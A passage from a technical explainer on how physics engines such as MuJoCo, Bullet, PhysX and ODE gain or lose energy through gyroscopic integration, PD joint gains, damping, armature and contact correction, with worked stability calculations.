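Taking the dot product with w′ makes the right-hand side zero, so the energy changes by −½(w′ − w)ᵀI(w′ − w). This has the same form as the explicit result but the opposite sign, so the body loses energy at every step unless it spins about a principal axis. In the worked example, the first step removes 0.0061 joules.

The unknown w′ appears twice on the right, so the engine has to solve a nonlinear equation in three unknowns. Catto does this with one step of Newton's method, which replaces the equation by its linear approximation:

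w′ = w − hK⁻¹(w × I w), with K = I + h([w]I − [Iw]).

Here [u] is the matrix that turns any vector x into u × x. Catto works in the body's frame, where I is constant. One Newton step leaves a small error, but the example body's energy still cannot rise as long as the body turns less than about 50 degrees per step. Catto tested the method on a spinning object that was filmed repeatedly flipping over on the International Space Station. Explicit integration reproduced the flips, but the energy grew without bound. Dropping the gyroscopic term removed the flips. Implicit integration reproduced the flips while the energy slowly fell.

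The implicit midpoint rule evaluates the term at the average velocity m = ½(w + w′):

I(w′ − w) = −h m × (I m).

Taking the dot product of both sides with m gives the exact energy change on the left and zero on the right, so the energy stays constant at any timestep. The length of the angular momentum vector also stays constant. Like the implicit step, the rule requires solving an equation for w′. Roblox's *Motion of Spinning Bodies* (2020), which credits Catto's talk as its main inspiration, chooses this rule for its good energy behaviour.

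RK4 does not conserve energy exactly, but its error per step shrinks with at least the fifth power of the timestep, and it does not require solving equations.

The source code by Coumans for Bullet, the engine that PyBullet runs on, implements several of these methods for separate rigid bodies. It has one explicit routine and two implicit ones, one in body coordinates and one in world coordinates. The explicit routine caps the gyroscopic torque, which limits the energy gain per step but does not remove it, because a capped torque applied explicitly still adds ½h² aᵀIa. Both implicit routines take a single Newton step on the same equation, so their results differ only by rounding. Bullet has enabled the body-coordinate routine by default since version 2.83.

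In the forum thread *Modelling a gyroscope in Bullet*, one user advises against the explicit option because it needs a very small timestep to be accurate. The game engine Defold still lists the explicit option in its settings. The Avian engine also uses Catto's solver, and its source file *semi implicit euler.rs* cites his slides.

### MuJoCo's midpoint rule, April to July 2026

MuJoCo's recommended integrator, implicitfast, leaves out the derivatives of gyroscopic and Coriolis forces. This keeps the matrix in its implicit update symmetric and therefore faster to factorise. But the integrator then handles these forces explicitly, which, according to MuJoCo's manual, can make fast-spinning free bodies with unequal inertias gain energy and diverge.

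On 14 April, in version 3.7.0, the developers added the implicit midpoint rule to the implicit and implicitfast integrators for the rotation of standalone free bodies. With no outside torque, the rule conserved kinetic energy to machine precision.

Four weeks later, in version 3.8.1, they restricted the rule to implicitfast and disabled it whenever fluid forces were active. According to the changelog, the midpoint step held external forces constant over the whole time step, which caused energy gain in fluids and with contacts.

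The algebra shows why this matters. With an outside torque N, the midpoint step becomes

I(w′ − w) = −h m × (I m) + hN,

and the dot product with m gives an energy change of hN·m. This is the correct work if N really is constant, but fluid drag weakens as the body slows. Suppose a light plate spins in water at 10 rad/s about a principal axis, so that the gyroscopic term is zero. The drag torque is −bw, and it is strong enough that hb/I = 3, where I is the inertia about that axis. If the engine holds the starting torque constant, w changes by −30 rad/s. The plate ends the step turning backwards at 20 rad/s, with four times its original energy. An implicit treatment of drag would have given 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5 rad/s. Below hb/I = 2, constant drag still removes energy, though at the wrong rate.

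Contacts probably failed for a similar reason. The constraint solver computes a contact force that should give the touching point a suitable velocity at the end of the step. If the midpoint rule then rotates the body differently than the solver predicted, the point doesn't move as intended. The floor can then do work on the body when it should do none, and the error repeats in every step as a body rolls.

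On 27 July, in version 3.11.0, the developers replaced the midpoint rule. The engine now finishes its ordinary solve, then solves the six equations of each standalone free body again with the derivative of the gyroscopic term included. For a freely spinning body, the rotational part of this update is the same formula as Catto's single Newton step. The update works with contacts and in fluids.

According to the MuJoCo manual, the new method stops a free body's kinetic energy from rising without an applied force, and steady spins about principal axes keep their energy almost exactly. Tumbling bodies lose energy at a rate that scales with (h|w|)² per step, which the manual calls mild damping. With a 10-millisecond timestep, the body in the worked example would lose about 0.3 per cent of its energy per step in the middle of a flip. At 2 milliseconds it would lose 0.014 per cent per step, which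 is still about 7 per cent per second while the flip lasts. For tumbling bodies that must keep their energy over long periods, the manual recommends RK4.

### The rolling ellipsoid and the linked pendulum

Two example models in the manual separate the effects on a single body from those in a chain. One is a free ellipsoid rolling down an inclined plane. The other is the complicated pendulum described earlier, in which several links exchange energy through Coriolis and centrifugal forces.

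| MuJoCo integrator | Treatment of gyroscopic and Coriolis forces | Rolling ellipsoid | Linked pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | explicit | diverges quickly | diverges quickly |
| implicitfast | implicit for standalone free bodies, explicit for chains | stable | diverges quickly |
| implicit | implicit | stable | loses energy |
| RK4 | four samples per step | – | conserves energy well |

The results match the algebra. The ellipsoid is stable wherever the engine treats its gyroscopic term implicitly. The July change does not help the pendulum. Its links are not standalone bodies, so implicitfast still treats their Coriolis forces explicitly.

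Like the pendulum, a legged robot does not get the special treatment, because its legs are attached by joints to its freely floating trunk. A box or ball that the robot handles does get it. The manual justifies omitting these derivatives for chains because they take the most computation and because the forces change rapidly only in fast-spinning bodies and complex pendulums, which are uncommon. The omission is reasonable for a walking robot with moderate joint speeds, but less safe for a policy in training that can swing a light limb at tens of radians per second.

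RK4 is not always the best choice for such a robot either. When velocity-dependent forces are large, a single-step method that treats them implicitly can be significantly more stable, according to the manual. MuJoCo's newer discrete integrator does not help with fast-turning chains, because its solver needs a positive-definite matrix and including the Coriolis derivatives would make the matrix lose that property. For mechanisms dominated by gyroscopic forces, the manual recommends the "implicit" integrator instead.

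## When stiff springs, dampers and motor gains add energy

A damper should only ever remove energy, but the plate in the earlier water example gained energy because the engine held the starting drag torque for a whole timestep. A strong damper in a robot's joint can add energy in the same way. Suppose a joint turns at velocity v, the link it moves has rotational inertia I, and the damping coefficient is b. If the engine computes the torque −bv at the start of the timestep and applies it until the end, the new velocity is

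v′ = v − (hb/I)v = (1 − hb/I)v.

If hb/I is below 1, the joint slows down. If hb/I is between 1 and 2, the joint reverses direction in every step but still loses speed. If hb/I is above 2, the joint reverses direction and ends each step faster than it began.

A light lower leg might have a moment of inertia I of 0.01 kg m². With a damping coefficient b of 5 N m s/rad and a timestep h of 5 milliseconds, hb/I is 2.5, so each step multiplies the velocity by −1.5 and the kinetic energy by 2.25. If the leg starts at 1 rad/s, it reverses direction at every step and reaches 58 rad/s after ten steps. A real damper of this strength would remove 92 per cent of the speed in the first 5 milliseconds.

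The work that the simulated damper does in one step is the torque times the angle turned, which we can calculate from the average velocity ½(v + v′):

−bv × h × ½(v + v′) = −hbv²(1 − hb/2I).

Once hb/I exceeds 2, this work is positive, which is impossible for a real damper. A force is called stiff when it changes too fast with position or velocity for the timestep to resolve. A more accurate explicit rule helps very little with stiff forces. RK4, for example, needs four force evaluations per step but raises the limit on hb/I only from 2 to about 2.79.

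The same arithmetic applies to a motor that responds to commands with a lag. MuJoCo can model the lag as a filter that moves the motor's output towards the command by a fraction h/t of the remaining distance in each step, where h is the timestep and t is the time constant. By this formula, the output overshoots the command when t is less than h, but diverges only when t is less than h/2. The manual, however, says that the filter diverges if t is less than h. A variant called filterexact uses the exact fraction, 1 − e^(−h/t), and is stable for any positive t.

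### The stability condition for a joint controller

Most simulated robots hold their joints in position with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller:

τ = kp(q* − q) − kd v.

Here q* is the target angle, often chosen by the policy. The gain kp acts like a spring between the joint and its target, and kd acts like a damper. Writing x for the position error q − q*, one step of semi-implicit Euler with a fixed target is

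v′ = v − (h/I)(kp x + kd v)
x′ = x + hv′.

To see whether a vibration grows, we can look for a motion in which each step multiplies both x and v by the same number λ. Substituting this into the two lines gives

λ² − (2 − A − B)λ + (1 − B) = 0, with A = h²kp/I and B = hkd/I.

The motion dies out if both solutions have a magnitude below 1. With positive gains, the joint becomes unstable when one solution passes −1. Setting λ = −1 turns the equation into 4 − A − 2B = 0, so the stability condition is

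h²kp/I + 2hkd/I < 4.

Without damping, this reduces to the spring's limit, h = 2/ω, and without stiffness it reduces to the damper's limit. The worked examples below use kp = 100 N m/rad, kd = 2 N m s/rad and a timestep of 5 milliseconds.

| Inertia at the joint (kg m²) | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.25 | stable; the error shrinks by a quarter per step |
| 0.005 | 4.5 | unstable; the energy grows 1.64-fold per step |
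| 0.005 plus 0.01 of armature | 1.5 | stable; the error shrinks by at least a third per step |

In the unstable case, λ is negative, so the joint reverses direction every timestep and vibrates at 100 Hz, four times the highest frequency a 50 Hz policy could command.

Damping contributes most to the instability in this example. For the lighter link, stiffness adds only 0.5 to the total, while damping adds 4, which alone reaches the limit. DART's *Simulation Stability Checklist* recommends adding damping, for example by raising kd, if a shorter timestep and lower stiffness don't stabilize a simulation. Raising an explicitly computed kd would make this joint less stable.

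Designers often choose gains from a natural frequency ω and a damping ratio ζ, with kp = Iω² and kd = 2ζIω. The condition then becomes z² + 4ζz < 4, where z = hω. With ζ = 1, which returns the joint to its target as fast as possible without overshoot, the limit on z is 0.83, compared with 2 without damping. This agrees with the advice in DART's *Control Gain Tuning (Discrete-Time)* to keep ω times the timestep well below 1. *Controlling Characters*, Liu's lecture on character animation, analyses the same update for a unit mass and gives 0.5 to 1 millisecond as a typical timestep for ordinary PD control.

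DART also suggests limiting the torque, which can stop the numbers from growing without removing the vibration. With a 10 N m limit, the unstable joint can settle into a steady vibration, with the full torque reversing its velocity between +5 and −5 rad/s at every time step. The simulation then never produces an invalid number, but a foot on the end of that link keeps striking the floor.

### Light links, posture and armature

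The inertia in the stability condition is the inertia the motor has to accelerate. A hip motor swings the whole leg, while an ankle motor moves only the foot, so with the same gains at every joint, the ankle usually becomes unstable first. Tan, Liu and Turk (2011), in *Stable Proportional-Derivative Controllers*, describe this problem in animated human figures. A single gain for the whole body could be too weak for the root, the body's base segment, to track well, yet stiff enough to make the hand unstable. Long chains of light links, such as the tail of a toy mouse in their experiments, made the problem worse.

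The inertia at a joint depends on both bodies it connects. Suppose a motor acts between two wheels on the same axle, each with an inertia of 0.01 kg m². If something holds one wheel still, the motor accelerates an inertia of 0.01 kg m², and the PD controller in the table is stable. If both wheels are free, the inertia for their relative motion is I₁I₂/(I₁ + I₂) = 0.005 kg m², and the same controller is unstable. A robot can therefore be stable with a foot on the ground and start to vibrate once the foot is in the air.

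Posture also changes the inertia. Suppose a hip swings a light lower leg, treated as a mass of 0.2 kilograms at the end of a weightless rod. With the leg stretched out, the mass is 30 centimetres from the hip and its inertia is 0.018 kg m². Folding the leg reduces the distance to 10 centimetres and the inertia to 0.002 kg m². With the gains in the table, this raises the left-hand side of the stability condition from 1.25 to 11.25. A test in a standing pose would miss this problem, but a policy that explores unusual poses during training could trigger it.

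For a robot with many joints in a fixed posture, the same derivation shows that the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹(h²Kp + 2hKd) must be below 4, where Kp and Kd are diagonal matrices of the gains. The least stable pattern of joint motion sets the limit for the whole robot.

Some engines adjust the gains to the posture automatically. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* describes acceleration drives, whose gains are set per unit of inertia. The engine computes the inertia at the joint at each step, so the drive weakens when the limb folds. NVIDIA warns that the calculation leaves out anything attached through contact, so a drive may seem too weak when a gripper holds a heavy object. It also warns that even these drives can become unstable.

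Armature is extra rotational inertia added to a joint to represent the motor's rotor. A gearbox with ratio n makes the rotor turn n times as fast as the joint, and the torque needed to accelerate the rotor is n times larger at the joint. The rotor therefore adds n² times its own inertia to the joint. For example, a rotor of 0.000025 kg m² behind a 20:1 gearbox adds 0.01 kg m², twice the inertia of the lighter link in the table. According to NVIDIA, this reflected inertia often dominates the other inertias at the joint. According to MuJoCo's changelog, its actuators have been able to add armature and damping to a joint since April 2026, scaled by the square of the gear ratio.

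For a geared motor, leaving out the armature makes the model less accurate and less stable. Adding an unrealistically large armature for stability makes the joint respond too slowly to every torque. In the table's example, the armature cuts the acceleration to a third. If the real rotor is lighter than that armature implies, a policy will learn to control a joint that is more sluggish than the real one.

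In *SKooP* (2026), D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that sets armature to zero by default, and then tested the policy in MuJoCo. They report that zero armature "causes failure" in MuJoCo, and they used 0.005 kg m² as the standard test value. None of the reported test runs failed, including one with only 0.002 kg m².

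D'Elia and colleagues do not explain the failure, so it may not have been numerical. But the policy failed at zero armature, the value it was trained with, so an unfamiliar armature value cannot be the reason. Explicitly computed torques on very light links would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between the two engines.

### When holding a torque is not a numerical fault

A real digital controller can also make a joint vibrate, even if the mechanics are perfect. It measures the joint, computes a torque and holds it for a time T. On average, the torque is based on a measurement that is T/2 old, and in that time the joint has moved by about vT/2. The spring part of the torque is therefore approximately

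−kp(x − vT/2) = −kp x + (kpT/2)v.

The last term pushes in the direction of motion, like a damper with a negative coefficient of −kpT/2. With kp = 100 and a hold time of 20 milliseconds, the joint needs at least 1 N m s/rad of damping to cancel it. Time spent computing the torque increases the effect because it makes the measurement even older.

If we replace the semi-implicit step with the exact motion under a constant torque, the same derivation as before gives two limits:

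kpT/2 < kd < 2I/T.

A vibration outside these limits would also occur on the real robot. The motor does positive work on the joint using energy from a battery, so the energy balance still holds. A simulator that reproduced this vibration would be correct, and removing the vibration would hide a fault in the robot's controller.

Whether a growing vibration is numerical can therefore depend on the hardware. In the table's unstable case, I is 0.005, kd is 2 and h is 5 milliseconds. A real controller that held its torque for 5 milliseconds would be exactly at the upper limit, 2I/T = 2, so the hardware would have a stability problem too. But real actuators often run at 1 to 10 kHz, according to NVIDIA, and at 1 kHz the upper limit is 10. The simulated vibration would then be an error caused by the 5-millisecond timestep. To tell the two cases apart, users can shorten the physics timestep while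 holding the torque for the same time as before. The vibration will disappear if it is numerical and remain if it is real.

In many training set-ups, the policy chooses a new target angle every 20 milliseconds, but the PD controller computes a new torque in every physics step, so each torque is held for one physics step. The torque is held for 20 milliseconds only if the program computes it once per policy action.

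### Making the damping implicit

The engine can prevent a damper from overshooting by using the velocity at the end of the step. MuJoCo's manual derives this update for a whole robot. Let a(v) be the acceleration at velocity v, and let D be the matrix that describes how strongly the forces resist a change in velocity. For a single damper, D is just b. The implicit update requires

v′ = v + h a(v′).

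Since v′ is unknown, the engine approximates the acceleration there as a(v) − M⁻¹D(v′ − v). Substituting this, multiplying by M and collecting the terms gives

(M + hD)(v′ − v) = hM a(v).

The right-hand side is the ordinary explicit change in momentum, which the engine divides by the effective inertia M + hD instead of M. For the single damper, this gives v′ = v/(1 + hb/I), so the joint slows without reversing. In the opening example, 29 per cent of the velocity remains after one step, which is more than the correct 8 per cent, but the energy can no longer grow.

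Applied to the PD controller, the update changes the stability condition to

h²kp/I < 4 + 2hkd/I.

The damping term is now on the other side of the inequality, so raising kd makes the joint more stable. With I = 0.005 and kd = 2, the joint is stable up to kp = 1,600. Here hkd is 0.01 kg m², and the joint moves exactly as it would with explicit damping and that much armature. Implicit damping therefore also makes a joint sluggish, but the inertia it adds shrinks with the timestep, while armature stays the same.

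The benefit depends on which forces the engine includes in D. MuJoCo's Euler integrator includes only joint damping. Its implicitfast integrator also includes the damping gains of actuators, so a kd that is unstable under Euler can be stable under implicitfast. The two integrators need about the same amount of computation, and stiff springs still limit the timestep of both.

An engine can include a gain in its implicit integration only if it has access to that gain. If a user's program computes the PD torque and sends the result to the engine, the engine treats the torque as constant over the time step. mjlab's *Actuators* therefore distinguishes built-in actuators, which use the engine's implicit integration, from explicit ones, which allow custom control laws. It warns that explicit actuators may be less stable, especially with high damping gains, as the stability condition predicts.

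### MuJoCo's discrete integrator

MuJoCo's discrete integrator also treats position implicitly. At the end of the step, a joint with acceleration a has moved by h(v + ha), so a spring of stiffness K pulls with an additional force of −hKv − h²Ka. Moving the part that contains a to the left-hand side gives

(M + hD + h²K)a = F − hKv + Jᵀf,

where F collects the applied and bias forces at the start of the step and f is the list of constraint forces. For a single PD-controlled joint, the effective inertia is I + hkd + h²kp. As kp rises, the effective inertia rises with it, so even a very stiff spring cannot make the joint overshoot by a growing amount. Joint and tendon springs, deformable bodies and position-controlled motors all remain stable well beyond the limit of 2/ω.

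The discrete integrator also uses this effective inertia when it solves for the constraint forces. With implicitfast, the solver computes contact forces using M, but the integrator then applies the update with M + hD. Suppose a contact force should stop a moving joint in one step. If I is 0.005 and hkd is 0.01, the integrator makes only a third of the intended change, so the joint keeps two thirds of its speed and the foot sinks further into the floor. The discrete integrator avoids this mismatch and also treats contact springs implicitly. MuJoCo recommends it when stiff springs, position servos or strong damping interact with contacts.

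However, implicit Euler adds damping to any vibration. When the vibration is slow compared with the timestep, the implicit spring acts as if it had an extra damper with a coefficient of about hkp. With kp = 100 and a 5-millisecond timestep, this is 0.5 N m s/rad, a quarter of the kd in the examples. With kp = 2,000, it is 10 N m s/rad, so a springy leg would lose much of its bounce.

The integrator also has several limits:

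- Because the effective inertia matrix must stay positive definite, springs that push a joint away from its rest position get no implicit treatment.
- With the projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS) solver, which corrects one constraint at a time, it leaves out actuator and tendon terms and integrates their forces explicitly. A user who combines the two gets no protection for stiff motor gains. For deformable bodies, the combination raises an error.
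- Cables, which can only pull, may still oscillate from one step to the next. For coarse timesteps, the manual advises keeping each cable's damping ratio below about 3, and lower when cables pull against each other on the same body.
- The acceleration it reports is the change in velocity divided by the timestep. Simulated accelerometers therefore give an average over the step, and the same state can produce different readings at different timesteps.

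The integrator is unfinished, and some combinations of features make it stop with an error. The evidence for it so far is mainly mathematical. The derivation shows why a linear spring stays stable, but it is little help in predicting how a legged robot with many contacts will behave, or how a policy trained with the extra damping will perform on hardware.

### Stable PD control and drives inside the engine

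Users can also obtain implicit damping without changing the engine's integrator. Tan and colleagues proposed a controller that predicts where the joint will be at the end of the step and computes the torque for that state:

τ = −kp(q + hv − q*) − kd(v + ha),

where q* is the target at the end of the step. The acceleration a depends on the torque, so the controller solves the equation of motion for both. This puts M + hKd on the left-hand side, the same effective inertia as implicit damping. The prediction of position uses only the old velocity, so the term h²Kp is missing.

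Tan and colleagues tested this on a pendulum with two hinges, using a timestep of 1/60 second. With kp at 30 and 300, both an ordinary PD controller and the new one were stable. At 3,000 and 30,000, the ordinary controller crashed the simulation, while the new one kept the first hinge within 0.018 radians of its target path. They also simulated a human figure hitting and catching balls with timesteps of 33 milliseconds, where an earlier system with ordinary PD control had needed 0.67 milliseconds.

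Their condition for stability is kd ≥ kp h. They prove it for a single joint under explicit Euler and found no exceptions in practice for larger systems. Most robot engines use semi-implicit Euler, which is missing from the list of rules they tested. Repeating the derivation for that rule gives

3h²kp < 4I + 2hkd.

The joint is then stable at any stiffness only if kd is at least 1.5 kp h. With kd equal to kp h and a very high kp, the position error eventually grows by a factor of 1.6 each step. Users who take the published condition as a general guarantee could therefore build an unstable joint, although many of the paper's gains provide far more damping than the minimum.

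The controller also needs the robot's inertia matrix and an extra solve if the simulator is separate from the control program. A 2020 follow-up, *Linear Time Stable PD Controllers for Physics-based Character Animation*, reduced the computation so that it grows in proportion to the number of joints. The faster version also improved the speed and quality of reinforcement learning for animated characters.

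Another option is to let the engine control the joint. In Nvidia's PhysX engine, a joint drive applies a constant torque during the step, but the engine computes it from the projected state at the end, as a reply in the forum thread *Damping of a Revolute Joint* explains. For a single joint, this means

(I + hkd + h²kp)v′ = Iv − hkp x,

which is stable for any positive gains. The user who started the discussion had suspected explicit Euler because the results changed with the timestep. But an implicit drive depends on the timestep too, since it adds the same damping of about hkp as MuJoCo's discrete integrator.

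Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd* describes its implicit actuator as integrating the PD law in continuous time and calls it generally more accurate than explicit PD at large timesteps. "Continuous time" overstates the accuracy of a single implicit step, which adds numerical damping. The comparison with explicit PD is fair near the stability limit, where explicit PD is close to diverging.

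The table compares the four methods under semi-implicit Euler for the lighter joint, with I = 0.005, kd = 2 and h = 5 milliseconds.

| How the engine or controller computes the torque | Effective inertia | Stable when | Highest stable kp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit PD | I | h²kp + 2hkd < 4I | none |
| Implicit damping | I + hkd | h²kp < 4I + 2hkd | 1,600 |
| Stable PD | I + hkd | 3h²kp < 4I + 2hkd | 533 |
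| Implicit spring and damper | I + hkd + h²kp | always | no limit |

Detailed motor models often have to use the explicit method, because the engine's built-in implicit drive doesn't model effects such as a speed-dependent torque limit. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* notes that torques from such external models can excite fast vibrations that the implicit drive would normally damp. Its example therefore gives every joint of a Franka robot arm an armature of 0.1 kg m². NVIDIA also recommends raising the physics rate above the default 60 Hz when the gains are very high.

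## How correcting overlap and joint error launches bodies

A floor pushes on a body only when the two touch, whereas a motor gain acts on its joint all the time. A hard floor is also far stiffer than most motors. The engine usually detects the contact after the body has sunk into the floor. It then has to push the two apart, and several common ways of doing this leave the body with extra speed.

Overlap has several causes. A foot can cross the surface between two collision checks, as in the earlier example where it ended 7 millimetres inside the floor. Soft contacts carry load only when the bodies overlap slightly. Motors can press a leg into the trunk when the constraint solver stops before finding the full contact force. A training program may also place a robot with its feet already in the ground.

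Joints go wrong in a similar way if the engine treats them as constraints between separate bodies. In the earlier example, the circling pin moves at 2 metres per second. In each 5-millisecond timestep, the engine moves it 10 millimetres in a straight line, which leaves it 0.1 millimetres outside its circle of radius 0.5 metres. Without correction, these errors would accumulate and open the joint by about 2 centimetres in one second.

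### Contact as a stiff spring

The simplest way to correct overlap is with a spring force proportional to its depth. For example, a 1-kilogram ball lands at 3 metres per second on a floor with a stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre. The simulation uses semi-implicit Euler with a timestep of 1/240 second, and gravity is small enough to ignore. A real spring would stop the ball after 3 millimetres, push with at most 3,000 newtons, and return the ball at 3 metres per second. The whole bounce would take 3.1 milliseconds, which is less than one timestep.

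If a step begins just as the ball touches the floor, the simulation goes as follows:

1. The overlap is zero at the start of the step, so the force is zero. The ball keeps its speed and sinks 12.5 millimetres.
2. The engine now measures a depth of 12.5 millimetres and computes a force of 12,500 newtons. Held for 1/240 second, this force changes the velocity by 52 metres per second, so the ball moves upwards at about 49 metres per second.
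3. At that speed the ball moves 20 centimetres in the same step. It is out of the floor at the next check, and no force acts on it any more.

The energy has risen about 270-fold, from 4.5 to about 1,205 joules. Both the entry and the exit add energy, because the engine keeps the force at its starting value throughout each step. On the way in, the ball compresses the spring without slowing down. At that compression the spring should hold 78 joules, but the ball arrived with only 4.5. On the way out, the force should fall to zero over 12.5 millimetres, but the engine applies its full value for the entire step.

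The bounce formula derived earlier doesn't apply here, because it requires z = hω to be below 2 and here z is 4.2. A ball that arrives at a random moment within a timestep gains energy in about 94 per cent of cases, and the average gain is about 90-fold. Even a ball released at rest on the surface is launched, because gravity pulls it 0.17 millimetres into the floor in the first step and the spring throws it upwards at 0.6 metres per second in the second.

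Keeping the energy error of a bounce near 1 per cent requires z = 0.2, or 5,000 steps per second for this spring. At 240 steps per second, the stiffness would have to fall to about 2,300 newtons per metre, and the landing ball would sink 6 centimetres. Adding an explicit damper to the original spring does not help. Critical damping, the least that prevents a bounce, requires a damping b of 2,000 newton-seconds per metre. For a ball of mass m at 240 steps per second, hb/m is then 8.3, more than four times the damper's stability limit.

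The MuJoCo manual describes a further weakness of spring-damper contacts. Their force depends only on position and velocity, not on the other forces acting on the body. If a motor starts pressing a foot down with 500 newtons, the floor's push does not increase until the foot has sunk further. This introduces a new error in each step, and the manual attributes the instability of such models to the constant correction of these errors. A constraint solver includes the motor's 500 newtons when it computes the floor's push.

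### Baumgarte stabilisation

Many engines treat a contact as a condition on velocity instead. The solver finds an impulse that leaves the bodies with no speed towards each other at the end of the step. DART uses this method and calls it generally robust, though still sensitive to the timestep. However, stopping the approach does not remove existing overlap.

Baumgarte stabilisation, named after the engineer Joachim Baumgarte, removes it by changing the condition. The bodies must now separate with a speed of at least

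β × depth / h,

where β is the fraction of the overlap to remove in one step. With β = 0.2 and 5 centimetres of overlap, this is 0.6 metres per second at 60 steps per second. At 240 steps per second it is 2.4 metres per second, because the engine now tries to remove the same centimetre in a quarter of the time.

Suppose the body has a mass of 1 kilogram and gravity is off. At 60 steps per second, the body leaves the first step with a speed of 0.6 metres per second and 4 centimetres of overlap left. The next step requires only 0.48 metres per second, but the body keeps its higher speed because a contact can push but not pull. It leaves the floor with 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, all of it added by the correction, since no spring stored energy when the overlap arose. At 240 steps per second, it leaves with 2.88 joules, sixteen times as much.

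Gravity can take the speed away again if the timestep is long enough. The required speed falls by β²×depth/h from the first step to the second, while gravity slows the body by gh. The body breaks free of the contact only if the first number is larger, which means

depth > gh²/β².

At 60 steps per second the threshold is 6.8 centimetres, so the floor lifts the body out of a 5-centimetre overlap without throwing it. At 240 steps per second the threshold is 4.3 millimetres, and the same overlap throws the body to about 25 centimetres above the floor.

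DART's checklist lists energy injection from contacts and constraints as a possible cause of slow drift, and recommends a shorter timestep as the first remedy for unstable contacts. A shorter timestep helps with stiff springs and fast impacts, but in an engine that keeps β fixed, it worsens the launch from an existing overlap.

An ordinary landing is much less dangerous. The overlap it creates is at most the distance the body travels in one step, so depth/h cannot exceed the landing speed. With β = 0.2, a foot that lands at 3 metres per second leaves at no more than 0.6 metres per second, with at most 4 per cent of its kinetic energy. The dangerous overlaps come from something other than the body's approach speed, such as a bad starting pose.

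### Joint limits, closed linkages and starting poses

A joint limit, like a contact, pushes in only one direction, so it can drive a joint back into range but cannot slow it down afterwards. With β = 0.2 and 240 steps per second, a knee that starts 0.1 radians beyond its limit must turn back at 4.8 rad/s. A foot at the end of a 30-centimetre lower leg then moves at 1.4 metres per second.

MuJoCo also treats joint limits as frictionless contacts. Its manual warns against locking a joint by giving it a very narrow range, since both limits can then become active at the same time. The manual instead recommends an equality constraint, which holds a quantity at a fixed value and can act in both directions.

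An equality constraint can pull as well as push, so it removes the correction speed as the error shrinks. A small initial gap in a joint at rest therefore adds little lasting energy. The added energy becomes a problem when motion keeps reopening the gap.

The number of joints exposed to this depends on the engine. Game engines typically represent every joint by constraints between separate bodies. MuJoCo describes most joints by their angles, so the connected links cannot drift apart, and it needs constraints only where links form a closed loop. MuJoCo's manual advises against using constraints for other joints because they make the simulation slower and less accurate.

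Before MuJoCo 3.7.0, the stabilisation term had to supply the circling pin's inward acceleration of 8 m/s². That term acts like a spring, so it pulls only when the two halves of the joint are separated. At MuJoCo's default settings, the gap would be about 3.2 millimetres. This gap changes whenever the linkage changes speed, and as the two halves move relative to each other, the constraint force does work that a rigid pin could not do.

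The April 2026 correction applies to "connect" constraints, which hold two bodies together at a point, and "weld" constraints, which also fix their relative orientation (MuJoCo's changelog). With the acceleration included, the gap in the example shrinks to about 0.3 millimetres. MuJoCo still omits the corresponding term for contacts, because computing it would require differentiating the contact's direction through all of collision detection.

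A weld also holds a part only weakly after an impact has twisted it half a turn out of place, because MuJoCo measures a weld's orientation error as the sine of half the angle, which hardly changes near 180 degrees.

A robot can start in a pose with overlapping shapes if the training program randomises joint angles, body height or terrain without checking the result. The overlap may also be between two parts of the robot. MuJoCo ignores contacts between a body and its parent, the link directly before it in the chain, so that neighbouring shapes at a joint do not push on each other permanently. This filter does not cover a thigh that overlaps the trunk if a small hip link sits between them in the chain. It also does not apply to contact pairs that the user has explicitly listed.

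An overlap can also go uncorrected until later in the episode. MuJoCo can put motionless objects to sleep, which removes them from most of the computation, and a user may start an object asleep while it is deep inside another. The engine skips the sleeping object's contacts with the floor until something wakes it. A robot that touches such an object could therefore trigger a launch unrelated to the force of the touch.

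### Error reduction and softness in ODE

The Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), an older free engine, has two settings for these corrections. The error reduction parameter (ERP) corresponds to β. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets the constraint give way in proportion to its force. If v′ is the separation speed at the end of the step and f is the contact force, the condition for an active contact becomes

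v′ = ERP × depth/h − CFM × f.

This is a spring and damper in implicit form. A spring of stiffness k and a damper b, both evaluated at the end of the step, push with f = k(depth − hv′) − bv′. Solving for v′ gives the same equation, with

ERP = hk/(hk + b) and CFM = 1/(hk + b).

For the ball in the first example, k = 1,000,000 with no damper gives an ERP of 1 and a CFM of 0.00024. The ball still sinks 12.5 millimetres, but it leaves at 2.7 metres per second instead of 49, with 79 per cent of its energy. With critical damping it leaves at 1.8 metres per second. The force now depends on how far the ball will move during the step, so it can't keep pushing at full strength after the overlap has gone.

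These formulas also let a user change the timestep safely by keeping k and b fixed and recalculating ERP and CFM. If k/b is 15 per second, ERP is 0.2 at 60 steps per second and 0.059 at 240. At 240 steps per second, a 5-centimetre overlap then produces at most 0.71 metres per second, compared with 2.4 if ERP stays at 0.2. As the timestep shrinks further, this maximum approaches k/b times the depth, or 0.75 metres per second. Shortening the timestep without changing ERP and CFM makes the spring stiffer, because k equals ERP/(h × CFM).

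The drawback of soft contact is that the body sinks until the spring carries its weight, so a heavy robot sinks further than a light one. Soft contact also doesn't make a deep starting overlap harmless, since a stiff spring compressed by 5 centimetres stores a lot of energy.

### Correcting the position separately

An engine can push a body out of overlap without adding kinetic energy if the correction changes the body's position but not its velocity. Bullet's split impulse does this by computing two velocities. The ordinary velocity keeps the bodies from approaching each other, and a temporary one reduces the overlap. The engine moves the body using both, then discards the temporary one. In the 60-hertz example, the body still rises 1 centimetre in the first step, but it starts the next step at rest.

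*Mechanical Models II*, part of the documentation for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, describes a separate setting for position stabilisation, which corrects both joint drift and overlap from collisions. One of the stabilisation methods computes the correction using only a diagonal mass matrix.

The correction still changes the system's energy a little. Lifting a 1-kilogram body by 5 centimetres adds 0.49 joules of potential energy, and moving a joint can stretch an attached spring. Speed calculated from successive positions also includes the correction, so a shift of 1 centimetre in 1/60 second appears as 0.6 metres per second even though the engine's own velocity is zero. A reward based on distance travelled would count the correction as progress.

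### Capping the separation speed

A cap keeps the Baumgarte condition but limits the speed it can require:

separation speed = the smaller of β × depth/h and v_max.

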